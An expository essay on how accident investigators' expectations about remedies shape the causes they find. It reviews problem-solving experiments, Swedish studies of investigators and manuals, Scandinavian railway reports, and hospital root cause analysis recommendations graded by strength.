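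Dawes's account gives no success rates, and the original experiment is hard to trace. One reader found that Maier often used this assembly-line problem, but he could not find a publication that matched the description in a search he admitted was not exhaustive. It may be the 1962 experiment with Solem, whose title also describes turning a choice into a problem. Dawes said he had often used the rule with his own groups, especially on very tough problems. He thought it helped, but acknowledged that he had no objective way to judge the results.

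Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, quoted Dawes at length in a widely read 2007 blog post, *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*. He extended the rule to people thinking alone and claimed that the habit of answering too soon gets worse as problems get harder. As an example, he described the many people who hear about the problem of building an AI that benefits the world and think they have solved it within fifteen seconds.

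Yudkowsky supports the first extension with a finding about 24 people who predicted which of two options they would choose. On average they gave the option they thought more likely a probability of 66%, so about eight of them (24 × 0.34) should have chosen the other one, but only one did. He concluded that people have usually decided by the time they can guess their answer. That seems a reasonable reading, but it doesn't show that they decided badly, since an early preference may be sound. The claim about harder problems rests on his and Dawes's experience. None of Maier's experiments described here varied the difficulty of the problem or tested the rule on people working alone.

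Maier's groups also lost very little by waiting to propose solutions. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the advice seemed to be the opposite of "avoid analysis paralysis". Another replied that the rule is about how to divide a fixed amount of time between studying the problem and solving it. Accident investigators often have no fixed amount of time, and people can die during the investigation. If the NTSB had applied the rule strictly, it could not have made its urgent request about Route 4.

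### Fixation on a familiar method

People can also get stuck on a solution even when no dominant colleague is pushing it. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942). His participants had to work out on paper how to measure a quantity of water with three jars of different sizes. In the practice problems, one formula always worked: fill jar B, then pour off enough to fill jar A once and jar C twice. Later problems could be solved with this formula or in a shorter way.

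| Jars A, B and C | Amount wanted | Practised formula (B − A − 2C) | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 6 = 20 | 23 − 3 |
| 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 6 = 18 | 15 + 3 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 6 = 42 (fails) | 28 − 3 |

Most people who had practised the formula kept using it even when one addition or subtraction would have been enough. People who had skipped the practice nearly always saw the short solution. In the middle rows of the table, using the formula took only a few extra seconds. It fails in the last row, where many people who had practised it found no solution. Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, which helped many of them, but not all.

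The effect doesn't disappear with expertise. For *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet asked strong chess players to find the quickest win in a position that contained a well-known five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one. Players who found the familiar checkmate often missed the shorter one, although similar players could find it when the familiar one was unavailable. The players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. So an investigator's sincere claim to have kept an open mind is not very strong evidence that he did.

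David Jansson and Steven Smith brought this research closer to engineering in *Design Fixation* (1991). They asked engineering students, and in one experiment professional engineers, to sketch designs for products such as a bicycle rack for a car or a coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some participants first saw an example with known faults. This group produced about as many designs as the others but copied more of the example's features, including some that the instructions had ruled out, such as the straw in the example coffee cup.

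Later researchers found that the effect depends on who is designing. In *Design and Other Types of Fixation* (1996), Terry Purcell and John Gero compared mechanical engineering students with industrial design students. The engineers tended to copy an example when it used principles they already knew. The industrial designers didn't become fixated in this way, and seemed determined to be different. In 2010 Julie Linsey and colleagues found fixation among university teachers of engineering design, who were largely unaware of it.

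If the same pattern holds for investigators, a familiar remedy should influence them more than one they have just heard about. That would fit Leplat and Rasmussen's observation about parts that are easy to replace. But the design experiments mostly count copied features, which can be good. An investigator who recommends a familiar warning light has made a mistake only if the evidence pointed to something better.

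### Experiments with investigators

Unlike participants in Luchins's problems, who receive all the information they need, investigators have to find theirs, and they can go wrong by never asking for a document or interviewing a witness. *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* (Woodcock, Drury and colleagues, 2005) criticised earlier research on investigators' bias for having participants judge what caused an accident without deciding what information to acquire. Woodcock and colleagues developed simulated investigations in which people do both, and used them in three studies.

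The psychologist Carla MacLean ran the experiments that come closest to this question. For her doctoral dissertation, *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) first surveyed professional investigators about what they know before an investigation begins. They usually knew the people, jobs and equipment involved in an incident, and they thought this knowledge was largely helpful. She then ran a mock industrial investigation, once with undergraduates and once with professional investigators, and found that prior knowledge affected how they investigated. MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013) later published research on the same subject in *Investigating Industrial Investigation*.

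Being influenced by prior knowledge isn't always an error. If a machine has failed several times, that is a good reason to inspect it first. Prior knowledge becomes harmful when investigators give it too much weight, or stop looking once they find the fault they expected. Having prior knowledge is also distinct from having a remedy in mind. An investigator may know that a press is unreliable but not how to fix it, or may favour a new training course while knowing nothing about the press. MacLean also tested whether teaching people about tunnel vision would reduce the bias, which is different from keeping remedies out of the inquiry.

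None of these experiments gave investigators a remedy or an accident model in advance, and none compared joined inquiries with separate ones, so the laboratory evidence for or against either arrangement is indirect.

An experiment on this question looks feasible. The trade magazine OHS (2024) described an exercise with 40 working investigators who had spent an average of about five and a half years in their current role. Each led an imaginary inquiry into a death at a remote site, with two officers to assist. Researchers could tell half of such a group beforehand that the employer had already developed a new training course, make the same evidence available to everyone on request, and compare what each half asked for and which causes it named. In another trial, they could directly test the effect of separating investigation from recommendation by telling half the investigators to write recommendations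 and the other half that somebody else would write them.

A good experiment of this kind can show that hearing about the training course changes what people look for, because the researchers decide at random who hears about it. It still can't show how large the change would be after a year's work. A laboratory result could overstate the bias in a real inquiry, because the NTSB's investigators had time to receive new evidence and reconsider their first ideas, and a volunteer with an hour has little time for either. It could also understate the bias, because people may grow more attached to a theory over a year, especially once they have defended it in public, and some early omissions are permanent, as when the FAA failed to test the Washington controllers for alcohol. Laboratory tasks also tend to have an answer that the researcher knows to be best, which is rarely true of an accident.

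### Solutions that help to reveal the problem

A serious objection to the advice to wait is that people often don't understand a problem until they try to solve it. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross found some evidence for this in *Creativity in the Design Process* (2001). They asked nine experienced industrial designers to think aloud while designing a litter system for Dutch trains. The designers began to solve the problem before they had finished defining it. Several realised, for example, that newspapers could be handled separately from other litter, and this changed what they thought they had to design. The study had no comparison group that waited, so it doesn't show whether the designers would have done worse by waiting.

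*Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs”*, an essay on problem solving in organisations, goes further and proposes that people can solve problems without formulating them first. Someone may come across a new tool and only then notice a need that it meets. This can clearly happen, but it is less reassuring in an accident inquiry, where that need may have had nothing to do with the accident.

Two people who commented on Yudkowsky's post gave anecdotal evidence that a proposed solution can expose what direct questions about the problem miss. One designed systems for clients, who often arrived with a solution but could not explain what it was for. He once handed a client his pen and asked whether it solved the problem. The client said no and, when asked how they knew, began to list what a solution would have to do. The other, a programmer, had repeatedly asked what a project was for and built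 a paper prototype of the software. When his manager tried it, they discovered that nobody needed the software and cancelled the project.

Experimental evidence also suggests that thinking about solutions is useful in its own way. In *Microfoundations of Problem Solving*, researchers directed some participants' attention to how they framed a problem and others' to how they would carry out a solution. The first instruction led participants to reorganise the elements of the problem, and the second to think more about the possible consequences of adopting the solution. The researchers found the same effects in a preregistered study. An accident inquiry needs both kinds of thinking, since a recommendation can fail if investigators misunderstand the accident or don't foresee the remedy's effects.

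A practical compromise is to write early solutions down and go back to the problem. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post had learned this in a problem-solving course, where the instructors also advised using the solutions to examine the problem further. For example, an investigator who thinks of a warning light for worn brakes could ask whether the brakes were worn enough to trigger the light and whether the driver would have stopped if he had seen it. If either answer is no, the investigator has learned something about the accident and can set the idea aside. The NTSB did much the same when it checked whether the missing ADS-B Out broadcast had mattered.

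## What investigation manuals prescribe and what investigators say they do

Laboratory experiments can show that a familiar remedy sometimes misleads people, but they show little about how working investigators arrive at causes and recommendations. A small group of researchers studied this more directly, mostly in Sweden, by reading investigation manuals and then questioning investigators. In the manuals, remedies follow from causes, but the investigators said that cost, authority and the remedies they already knew affected what they recommended and sometimes how far they traced the causes.

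### Eight manuals and two principles

Organisations adopt a written method partly so that the result of an investigation won't depend on who leads it. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), a survey for Sweden's nuclear regulator, supported that aim but found that most methods concentrate on analysis, in which investigators work out what happened from the evidence they have. These methods give little or no guidance on planning the investigation, collecting evidence, recommending changes, carrying them out or checking whether they helped. They still affect those stages, because a method that people use regularly influences which data they collect, and the explanation they reach limits to some extent what they can recommend.

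In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel published a comparison of eight investigation manuals, looking at each manual's accident model, the kinds of factors it covered and the activities that made up an investigation. All eight manuals used what the researchers called complex linear models. In these models, causes lead to effects along several paths that meet, and an investigator can trace each path backwards. In Leplat and Rasmussen's lorry accident, for example, the faulty brakes, the heavy load and the detour came together. Investigators who use such a model may find it harder to spot an accident caused by interactions between parts that each worked as intended.

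The manuals did better on the kinds of factors they covered, which generally included people, technology, organisation and information. A manual with this coverage can still be narrow in another respect, for example if it directs investigators to look at management on the assumption that management must have contributed through some identifiable failure.

The researchers drew two principles from the comparison. The first, "what you look for is what you find", means that the causes in a report reflect the assumptions of the accident model behind it. The second, "what you find is what you fix", means that people typically try to correct the specific causes investigators identify. If both hold, the choice of accident model indirectly determines the remedies, much as Leveson had argued about event chains.

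A manual can show what its writers assumed about accidents, but not whether investigators follow it or would have found other causes with a different one. The manuals also give uneven help with the second principle. *Olycksutredning och sedan* (roughly, "Accident investigation, and then?"; Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012), a Swedish report on the second part of the same research project, repeats a finding from the first part that the manuals and policy documents strongly supported analysing accidents and writing reports. Their support for designing, introducing and following up remedies was weaker and more varied. An investigator who has traced an accident to poor supervision may therefore have had a careful procedure for reaching that finding but have very little help with the recommendation.

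Over a longer period, failed remedies can also change investigation methods. Hollnagel and Speziali note that people have often developed new methods because the old ones couldn't explain a new type of accident, but have sometimes done so because recommendations based on the usual explanations hadn't brought the expected improvement. This influence is healthy, since a remedy's failure is evidence that the explanation behind it was incomplete, but it is slow. Hollnagel and Speziali estimate that methods typically lag behind changes in technology and organisations by 20 years or more.

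### What decides a recommendation besides the cause

In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators to find out what happens in practice. Six worked in health care, four worked on road accidents, and three each came from railways, shipping, nuclear power and the national Work Environment Authority. Most of the interviews took place in 2007.

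According to a summary by Ben Hutchinson, who reviews safety research, the investigators in the paper believed that they fixed what they found. But when they described their work in detail, they mentioned many other things that decided the outcome, some of which limited the causes they could find. Time and money ran short, and investigators had trouble reaching people outside their own company. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to examine management's part in an accident.

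Some investigators said that cost played no part in their choice of remedies, while others admitted that it did, and sometimes they proposed a cheaper remedy while waiting for a better one. They might direct a recommendation at their own organisation because that was easier than changing somebody else's. They tended to prefer remedies that were easy to understand and already known to work. Some investigations identified fixes that the organisation had been considering before the accident, so the report mainly added support for them. In some cases someone else decided which recommendations to carry out.

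The investigators also described different rules for when to stop. These included stopping after ticking off all the facts, stopping once the chain of events seemed complete, going three steps back from the accident, and stopping at about five fixes. The last rule is close to Rasmussen's third reason for stopping, the availability of a cure. The study found that many investigations ended at "preventable causes", where the investigators could find a remedy that was practical at the time.

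In the manuals, investigators establish the causes and then derive remedies from them. But in the interviews, investigators said that the remedies they expect to be able to use can also determine which causes they pursue.

The conflict is smaller for considerations such as cost, because these can change a recommendation without changing a finding. Suppose a hospital's investigators find that a ward had too few nurses on the night a patient died. They have no power over staffing, so they recommend a new checklist. Readers can see that the checklist doesn't deal with the shortage, and can ask why. But if the investigators had assumed from the start that staffing was outside their control, they might never have looked at the rosters, and readers couldn't tell from the report that anything was missing.

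To the researchers, most of the influences resembled the ordinary organisational pressures that contribute to accidents, such as a shortage of time, more than flawed thinking. They allowed that it may be rational, in a pragmatic way, to consider what is possible and then choose reasonable fixes. A small team with two weeks probably should spend them on things the hospital can change. The researchers objected to treating the result as though it followed from the evidence alone. They also doubted that better methods would solve the problem, because a more thorough method doesn't give anyone more time or a more tolerant manager. None of the investigators had mentioned poor methods as an obstacle.

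Choices that are sensible in each investigation can mislead people who read the reports together. Lundberg and colleagues point out in the Swedish report that causes nobody investigates or corrects don't enter the accident statistics in the same way as the others. Suppose that, among 100 accidents, understaffing contributed to 40 and confusing medicine packages to 20. Investigators look into the packages every time, because they can ask for a different supplier, but they look into staffing in only a quarter of the cases where it mattered. The statistics would then include 10 accidents involving understaffing and 20 involving packages. A planner using them would rank packages first, although understaffing contributed to twice as many accidents.

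### What investigators can say about themselves

Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues (2010), in *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, surveyed a larger group, 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, the nuclear industry and the rescue services. The phase in which they suggested remedies was comparatively short and generally not well supported, which agrees with what the manuals contain. The investigators also thought they had too few people, and they made little use of their organisations' existing data from risk analyses and audits.

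The remedy phase may be short for more than one reason, and we can't tell which from its length alone. Investigators may need little time for remedies because they have had them in mind since early in the inquiry, as Rasmussen's argument would suggest, or they may spend their time on the causes and rush the recommendations at the end. The first explanation would be a reason to keep remedies out of the early stages, while the second would be a reason to give them more attention.

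Most of the 108 survey respondents thought their investigations were free from pressure to follow a specific direction, but some of the interviewed investigators described managers who disliked criticism. These findings can both be true, because an investigator who has never received a hint about what to conclude may still avoid criticising management if the last report that did so caused trouble. People may also fail to notice an influence on their own thinking, as the chess players in Bilalić's experiment did.

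For the same reason, the interviews are more convincing when investigators describe particular habits than when they judge their work as a whole. An investigator can know from his own practice that "we stop at about five fixes," but "we fix what we find" is a general judgement, and the same people's descriptions contradicted it. Even detailed descriptions can't show how many important causes the search for practical remedies has left out, because an investigator who never looked into a cause can't say what he would have found.

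The 22 interviews also cannot show how common a habit is. Even if the interviewees had been a random sample and half had described stopping at preventable causes, the share among all Swedish investigators could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Most sectors had only three interviewees, too few for a meaningful comparison between, say, shipping and nuclear power. All of them worked in Sweden, where laws and working customs may make it easier or harder to criticise an employer than elsewhere. The survey is larger, but it records opinions that the researchers did not check against the investigators' case files.

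Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel worked on the manual comparison, the interviews and the survey, and they reused the interviews, with a few added, in their later work on resistance to recommendations. The agreement among several of their papers is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among separate research groups would be.

More recent work tries to make investigators aware of these influences. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022), in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, held workshops in which incident investigators at a Swedish air traffic services provider tried to identify features of their own organisation that interfered with their inquiries. The researchers turned the results into a set of discussion cards. They chose an organisation with advanced methods and a very good safety record because recent research had found everyday working pressures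 even there. Such workshops can help with obstacles that investigators recognise when asked, but they will help less with causes that none of the participants has thought of.

### Recommendations that people will accept

Investigators' expectations about remedies often come from experience with the people who have to carry them out. In *Strategies for dealing with resistance to recommendations from accident investigations*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) used 25 interviews, the original 22 and three with air traffic control investigators, to identify four kinds of resistance. The organisation may lack money, have the money but not give safety priority, ignore even the legal minimum, or be willing to act only if the investigator gives good reasons.

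The Swedish report lists 18 strategies that investigators used in response. The researchers compiled the list from remarks scattered through the interviews, and no single investigator described all of it. Seven of the strategies concern cost. At one extreme, investigators demand the change whatever it costs, and at the other they propose nothing they think the recipient will find too expensive. In between, some attach a price to each recommendation or offer several versions at different prices. One investigator thought it worth proposing expensive measures that the recipient would probably refuse, since people may change their minds when the same proposal comes back after several accidents.

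Where safety had low priority, some investigators recommended less than they thought the evidence justified. In one case, they thought a 30 km/h speed limit was warranted through an entire town, but recommended it for a shorter stretch because they expected drivers not to accept it. Others made fewer recommendations, or addressed them to a different body that could also improve the situation. As a last resort, they might remind the recipient that journalists can read public investigation reports, which sometimes worked.

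A later reader can learn more if investigators estimate the cost of an expensive remedy and leave the decision to the recipient, because the remedy and the reason for it stay on record. If they leave the remedy out, the reader can't tell whether they rejected it, forgot it or never thought of it. The investigators in the speed limit case could have kept both the evidence and the chance of acceptance by stating in their findings that traffic was too fast throughout the town, then recommending the shorter stretch as a first step. A staged inquiry makes this easier, because investigators complete the findings before anyone considers what the recipient will tolerate.

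Strategy can affect findings too. The researchers warn that investigations that once examined a balanced set of factors can become lopsided if some types of remedy are never accepted. An investigator who has seen a road authority reject ten proposals about road design may not collect the evidence for an eleventh. This is plausible, but the interviews were about how investigators get recommendations adopted, so they are better evidence that remedies are rejected than that rejection changes what investigators examine. They also give only the investigators' side. The researchers suggest studying the recipients as well, who might describe some of their resistance as a reasonable objection to a poor proposal.

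### What three railway boards wrote in their reports

Reports are a useful check on interviews because investigators wrote them for another purpose. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) analyses 35 railway accident reports that three Scandinavian boards published in 2008 and 2009. It calls the boards A, B and C, but an earlier version, *Learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2010), names the countries as Sweden, Norway and Denmark.

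In the analysis section of each report, the researchers marked every sentence that described something as contributing to the accident. They assigned each sentence to one of three levels: equipment, physical processes and the actions of staff; the company and its management; or regulators, industry associations and government. About three quarters of the sentences described a departure from what the investigators expected, such as a malfunction or a broken rule. A second person coded about a third of the reports. The two coders agreed on 80% of the sentences to include and on the level of 96% of those.

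| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Average length in pages | 44 | 24 | 13 |
| Sentences giving a cause | 1,043 | 398 | 135 |
| Median per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Equipment, physical processes and staff actions | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Company and management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Regulators, associations and government | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Consistent use of a formal method | Yes | Yes | No |

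The three boards divided their attention among kinds of causes in nearly the same way, although A and B used formal methods and C had no specific one. Cedergren and Petersen concluded that formal methods have a limited effect on which kinds of causes receive attention. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that you find what you look for, if the manual is supposed to determine what you look for. The principle could still hold if all three boards shared an unwritten accident model. According to an article published by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, people rarely recognise the models behind their methods. The boards' results may also be similar simply because railway accidents in neighbouring countries are much alike.

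Board A's reports contained on average about 18 sentences each on company and management causes, and board C's about three, a large difference that the percentages don't show. Formal methods may have helped A find more of these causes, but A also wrote much longer reports, and C had the smallest staff of the three boards. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because C was the only board without a formal method and more than 100 of its 135 sentences came from four reports.

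Cedergren and Petersen attribute the emphasis on equipment and staff to the investigators' own backgrounds. Two representatives of each board told them that most investigators had worked in technical or operational jobs, for example as train drivers or maintenance staff. None of the boards had more than four dedicated railway investigators. A former driver will plausibly notice more problems in the cab than in a ministry, but all three boards employed similar people, so there was no board of lawyers or organisational psychologists to compare them with. Another possible explanation is that evidence about a broken wheel is easier to find than evidence about a decision taken years earlier.

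Counting sentences doesn't measure importance, either. A report may need twenty sentences to explain how a brake failed and only one to say that no authority was responsible for the level crossing. The NTSB put the FAA's placement of Route 4 first in the probable cause in its Potomac report, but a sentence count might have made it look minor. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that these boards wrote little about regulators and government. Cedergren and Petersen argue that this matters because a recommendation to change an organisation is unlikely to work if the investigators haven't analysed how it operates.

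*Learning from accident investigations* suggests that boards covering several kinds of transport could share specialists in subjects such as psychology and law. Merging boards doesn't achieve this by itself. Board C's aviation and railway investigators shared a building but hardly worked together, because each side considered its field too specialised to learn from the other. Board B used one method and one pool of specialists for all its sectors. None of the three boards routinely brought in an expert on human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act at work, and board C had none available, although the paper reports that about half of all the boards' recommendations concerned human factors.

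## What recommendations contain and whether they are carried out

The railway studies looked mainly at causes. The best evidence on recommendations comes from hospitals, where researchers have graded thousands of them by how likely they are to work and expect most to achieve little. It is harder to establish why investigators make these recommendations or whether carrying them out prevents harm.

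### How the action hierarchy ranks remedies

Researchers often grade hospital recommendations with the action hierarchy, a ranking from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A remedy ranks higher the less it relies on people to remember something or change their habits. If a nurse connected a feeding tube to a patient's intravenous line, a lesson on telling the tubes apart would be a weak remedy, a bedside checklist a medium one, and a feeding tube that won't fit the intravenous line a strong one.

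The table gives examples from the version that *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) used to review research on hospital recommendations.

| Strength | Examples of remedies |
|---|---|
| Strong | Standard equipment or processes, changes to buildings, parts that people cannot connect wrongly, simpler processes, visible involvement of leaders |
| Medium | Checklists, better software, more staff, fewer distractions, audits, improvements to an existing policy |
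| Weak | Training, warnings, double checks, meetings about the event, new policies or procedures |

Some of the hierarchy's boundaries look arbitrary. For example, writing a new policy is rated weak, but improving an old one is rated medium. Lea and colleagues point out that such rankings mostly come from outside health care, and that very little evidence from hospitals supports them. The hierarchy also grades remedies by type, regardless of whether they suit the cause, so a hospital that standardised the wrong piece of equipment would get credit for a strong remedy.

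Military accidents offer some support for the ranking, but also some reason for caution. *Recommendations*, a chapter in a book on incident investigation, reports that the US Army had warned soldiers not to use certain heaters in unventilated spaces. Many ignored the warning and used the heaters in their tents, and several died. Given the ranking, this is what one would expect of a warning.

But physical changes to a site can fail too, even though they rank as strong in the hierarchy. After four incidents in eight months at the Udairi bombing range in Kuwait, staff altered the target, built a tower to mark an observation post and painted its roof white with a red cross. Another "friendly fire" accident followed, and the investigators concluded that pilots still found the posts and targets hard to see.

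### What hospital investigators recommend

Most US hospitals use root cause analysis after serious events. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, studied 302 of these analyses done at one large teaching hospital from 2001 to 2008. Only 106 proposed any remedy. The hospital's teams could close a case as "standard of care met, no action needed", and the researchers found no remedies in those cases, although a hazard can remain even when staff do their jobs properly.

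The 106 analyses contained 499 remedies. (The paper's abstract says 731, but its percentages fit the lower figure.) Training made up 20% of them, process changes made up almost as many, and reminders of existing policy made up 15%. Changes to the physical surroundings and to computer systems accounted for about 5% each. In one case, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", partly blamed human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings.

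A larger Australian study, *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), examined all 227 root cause analyses of sentinel events (a category of very serious harm) in the state of Victoria's public health system from 2010 to 2015. An expert classified 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. In 72% of the analyses, no recommendation was strong.

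The finding that 72% of analyses had no strong recommendation adds little to the other figures. The analyses contained about five recommendations each. If 8% of recommendations were strong and these were distributed at random, the probability that an analysis with five recommendations had no strong ones would be 0.92⁵, or about 66%. The observed 72% is only slightly higher, so strong remedies were rare nearly everywhere, and we don't need to assume that a few good hospitals produced most of them.

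More recent investigations look much the same. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023, 100 from each of three Australian states. The investigations contained 1,006 recommendations, some of which received more than one grade. About 6% of the grades were strong. The most common type of recommendation was to review or improve an existing policy, which counts as medium, so the large medium share does not mean that hospitals were redesigning much.

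Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, studied 22 reports that England's national health safety investigator published in 2021 and 2022. Of the 39 recommendations they identified, 36 were weak and none was strong, even though the investigator is independent of the hospitals and can address bodies with wider powers.

| Study | Recommendations from | Number | Strong | Medium | Weak |
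|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | Victoria, 2010–2015 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | Three Australian states, 2022–2023 | 1,006 | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Lea and colleagues | Hospitals in ten studies | 3,262 | 7% | 28% | 65% |
| Peerally and colleagues | England's national investigator, 2021–2022 | 39 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The rows are not fully independent, because Lea's review includes the Victorian recommendations and Peter Hibbert worked on both Australian studies, which used versions of the same criteria. The third row also leaves out 1,317 recommendations that did not fit the hierarchy, about half of them because they were too vague. One example, "provide counseling", accounted for 280 recommendations in a Brazilian hospital. Still, strong remedies were scarce in every sample.

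### Why weak remedies are common

One explanation is that weak remedies are readily available. A hospital already has staff meetings, training sessions and a policy manual, so its investigators can recommend using them without inventing anything. The sponge case fits this explanation well.

Bowditch and colleagues argue that investigators' focus on individuals led to weaker recommendations. Of the contributing factors they classified, 47% concerned people, such as poor communication in a team, and only 19% concerned the organisation. But they compared totals and did not trace each recommendation back to the factor it was meant to address. Investigators who expected to recommend training could instead have paid most attention to what staff had done, which would produce the same totals.

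Investigators' limited authority could also produce this pattern. A hospital team can't rewrite a national standard or change how a manufacturer designs its pumps. Lea and colleagues suggest that internal investigators may concentrate on what they think they can change, as the Swedish investigators admitted doing. Only 2% of the factors in the Australian reports concerned anything outside the health service.

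The English results suggest that authority isn't the whole explanation, since a national investigator would otherwise be expected to make stronger recommendations. This evidence isn't decisive, because England's investigator can't compel anyone, and the bodies it writes to mostly issue guidance, set standards or inspect. New guidance is a weak remedy on the hierarchy, but it may be what such a body can provide. Peerally and colleagues accept that national recommendations may properly deal with policy and training, in the hope that hospitals will turn them into something stronger, but their interviews suggest that this is far from straightforward.

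The English study has better evidence on cost. In two focus groups with 12 investigators, some said they had softened recommendations because the recipients called them unachievable. One said a lack of money or political will could rule out the right thing to do. These investigators had a stronger remedy in mind and gave it up after the analysis, so ending the inquiry too early can't explain their weak recommendations, although it might explain others.

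Organisations also disagree about whether investigators should consider cost. A US Army handbook tells accident boards not to let existing budgets or staffing influence a recommendation too much, while staff of a local hospital reporting system were told to "target the doable". *Recommendations* defends the hospital's approach because volunteers ran such systems with few resources and kept introducing safety improvements for more than a decade, whereas the Army could expect to find large sums if an accident justified them.

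Deadlines probably also favour quick remedies. At the hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied, a team of six to eight people completed an analysis within 30 to 60 days, usually after one or two meetings. *Putting patient safety first* (2020), from Victoria's health safety agency, Safer Care Victoria, gives hospitals 30 working days to submit an analysis and another three months to report progress on the recommendations. Nobody has to finish a redesign in that time, but a manager who must soon show progress has a reason to prefer a training session to new equipment.

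Some causes are local, and a weak remedy may suit them. If a nurse misused a new pump because nobody had shown her how it worked, she needed training, even if a better pump would also have helped. Kellogg and colleagues couldn't check for this because the database they used lacked the detail to judge each remedy in context. Grading remedies by type doesn't show whether they suited the cause either.

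These explanations overlap, since a remedy that is too slow, too expensive or outside the investigators' authority is hardly "available" in Rasmussen's sense. But they call for different reforms. If deadlines are the problem, investigators need more time. If cost is the problem, the remedies need more funding, and moving recommendations to another body would achieve little unless that body had a larger budget. Keeping remedies out of the early stages of an investigation would help only if considering them then distorts the search for causes, and counts of recommendations can't establish whether it does.

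### Several methods for one accident

The method of investigation may also be to blame. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2016) objected that the name implies one root cause, or only a few. It also criticised timelines and the "five whys", in which investigators keep asking why the previous event happened. Both tend to produce the simple chains of events that Leveson criticised, and if a chain ends with a nurse's mistake, retraining the nurse will look like the natural remedy.

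One way to test this is to analyse the same accident with several methods. AcciMap, which Rasmussen developed with Inge Svedung, is a diagram that arranges causes in levels from equipment up to government and shows how they connect. HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, sorts errors and the conditions behind them into fixed categories. STAMP, Leveson's model, treats an accident as a failure to keep a hazardous process under control. An analyst who has to fill in a level for government will probably write more about government than one who doesn't.

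Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, in *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, reviewed 26 studies that used AcciMap between 2000 and 2015. A few compared AcciMap with other methods. For example, one study of an outdoor recreation accident also used HFACS and STAMP, and a railway study also used STAMP and the Australian transport safety investigator's model.

Such comparisons can confuse the effect of the method with that of the person using it. Fifteen of the 26 studies did not explain how the diagram was built. In the others, one or more of the authors usually built it, and their colleagues then reviewed it. Two diagrams may therefore differ because two people read the evidence differently. The review compared the studies under ten headings, which included the number of causes but not the recommendations, so it does not help determine whether a method that finds different causes also leads to different remedies.

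The Australian reports cannot settle this either. In nearly all of them, the investigators claimed to take a systems approach, looking beyond individuals to the organisation and its surroundings, but only four of the 300 used AcciMap. Root cause analysis was the most common method, at 39%. Bowditch and colleagues left a comparison of the methods to future research. They mention aviation studies in which human factors experts identified 15 or 16 contributing factors per incident, compared with a median of two in the Australian hospital reports. Expertise or the greater detail of aviation records could explain the gap as easily as method.

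Weak remedies also appear outside root cause analysis. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* found that most of the proposals it examined were weak or vague, or lacked a specific action. Replacing root cause analysis with another method is therefore less likely to be enough to strengthen remedies.

To compare methods fairly, researchers could train several teams in each method, give every team the same evidence and ask for recommendations. People who did not know which method a team had used could then grade the recommendations. Having several teams per method would help researchers separate the effect of the method from the habits of the people using it.

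### Accepted, completed and effective

A recipient can accept a recommendation without carrying it out, and even a completed recommendation may not prevent any accidents. The FAA accepted and completed the Route 4 change almost at once, but when a recipient accepts a proposal to develop new equipment, the work may take years.

Investigators can also raise their acceptance rate by asking for less. Suppose a body makes 90 recommendations for new guidance and 10 for redesigned equipment, and the recipients accept all the guidance and refuse all the redesigns. Its acceptance rate is 90%, although it got none of the changes most likely to last. If it stops asking for redesigns the following year, its rate could rise to 100%.

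The English study shows why a favourable reply to a recommendation may not lead to action. The national investigator publishes recipients' responses because it has no other way to put pressure on them. One investigator said that some replies sounded positive but gave the impression that nothing would happen. The researchers also interviewed 11 senior people at organisations that receive the recommendations. One organisation had a tracking system only for very high-profile recommendations. At another, some recommendations that fell outside existing plans "ended up in the bin".

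The recipients also had reasonable complaints. One said that investigators had not measured the scale of the problem or the cost of solving it. Another said "we're drowning in it", referring to the number of bodies issuing recommendations. Safer Care Victoria's *Sentinel Event Annual Report 2020–21* (2022) counts 1,041 recommendations arising from 520 findings in one year. A hospital manager can't give hundreds of proposals equal attention, and may sensibly begin with those that fit work already under way.

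Peerally and colleagues suggest that recipients report again after 12 months, so that readers can compare the recipients' promises with their actions. They also propose a staged arrangement in which recipients could comment on feasibility but not alter the safety conclusions.

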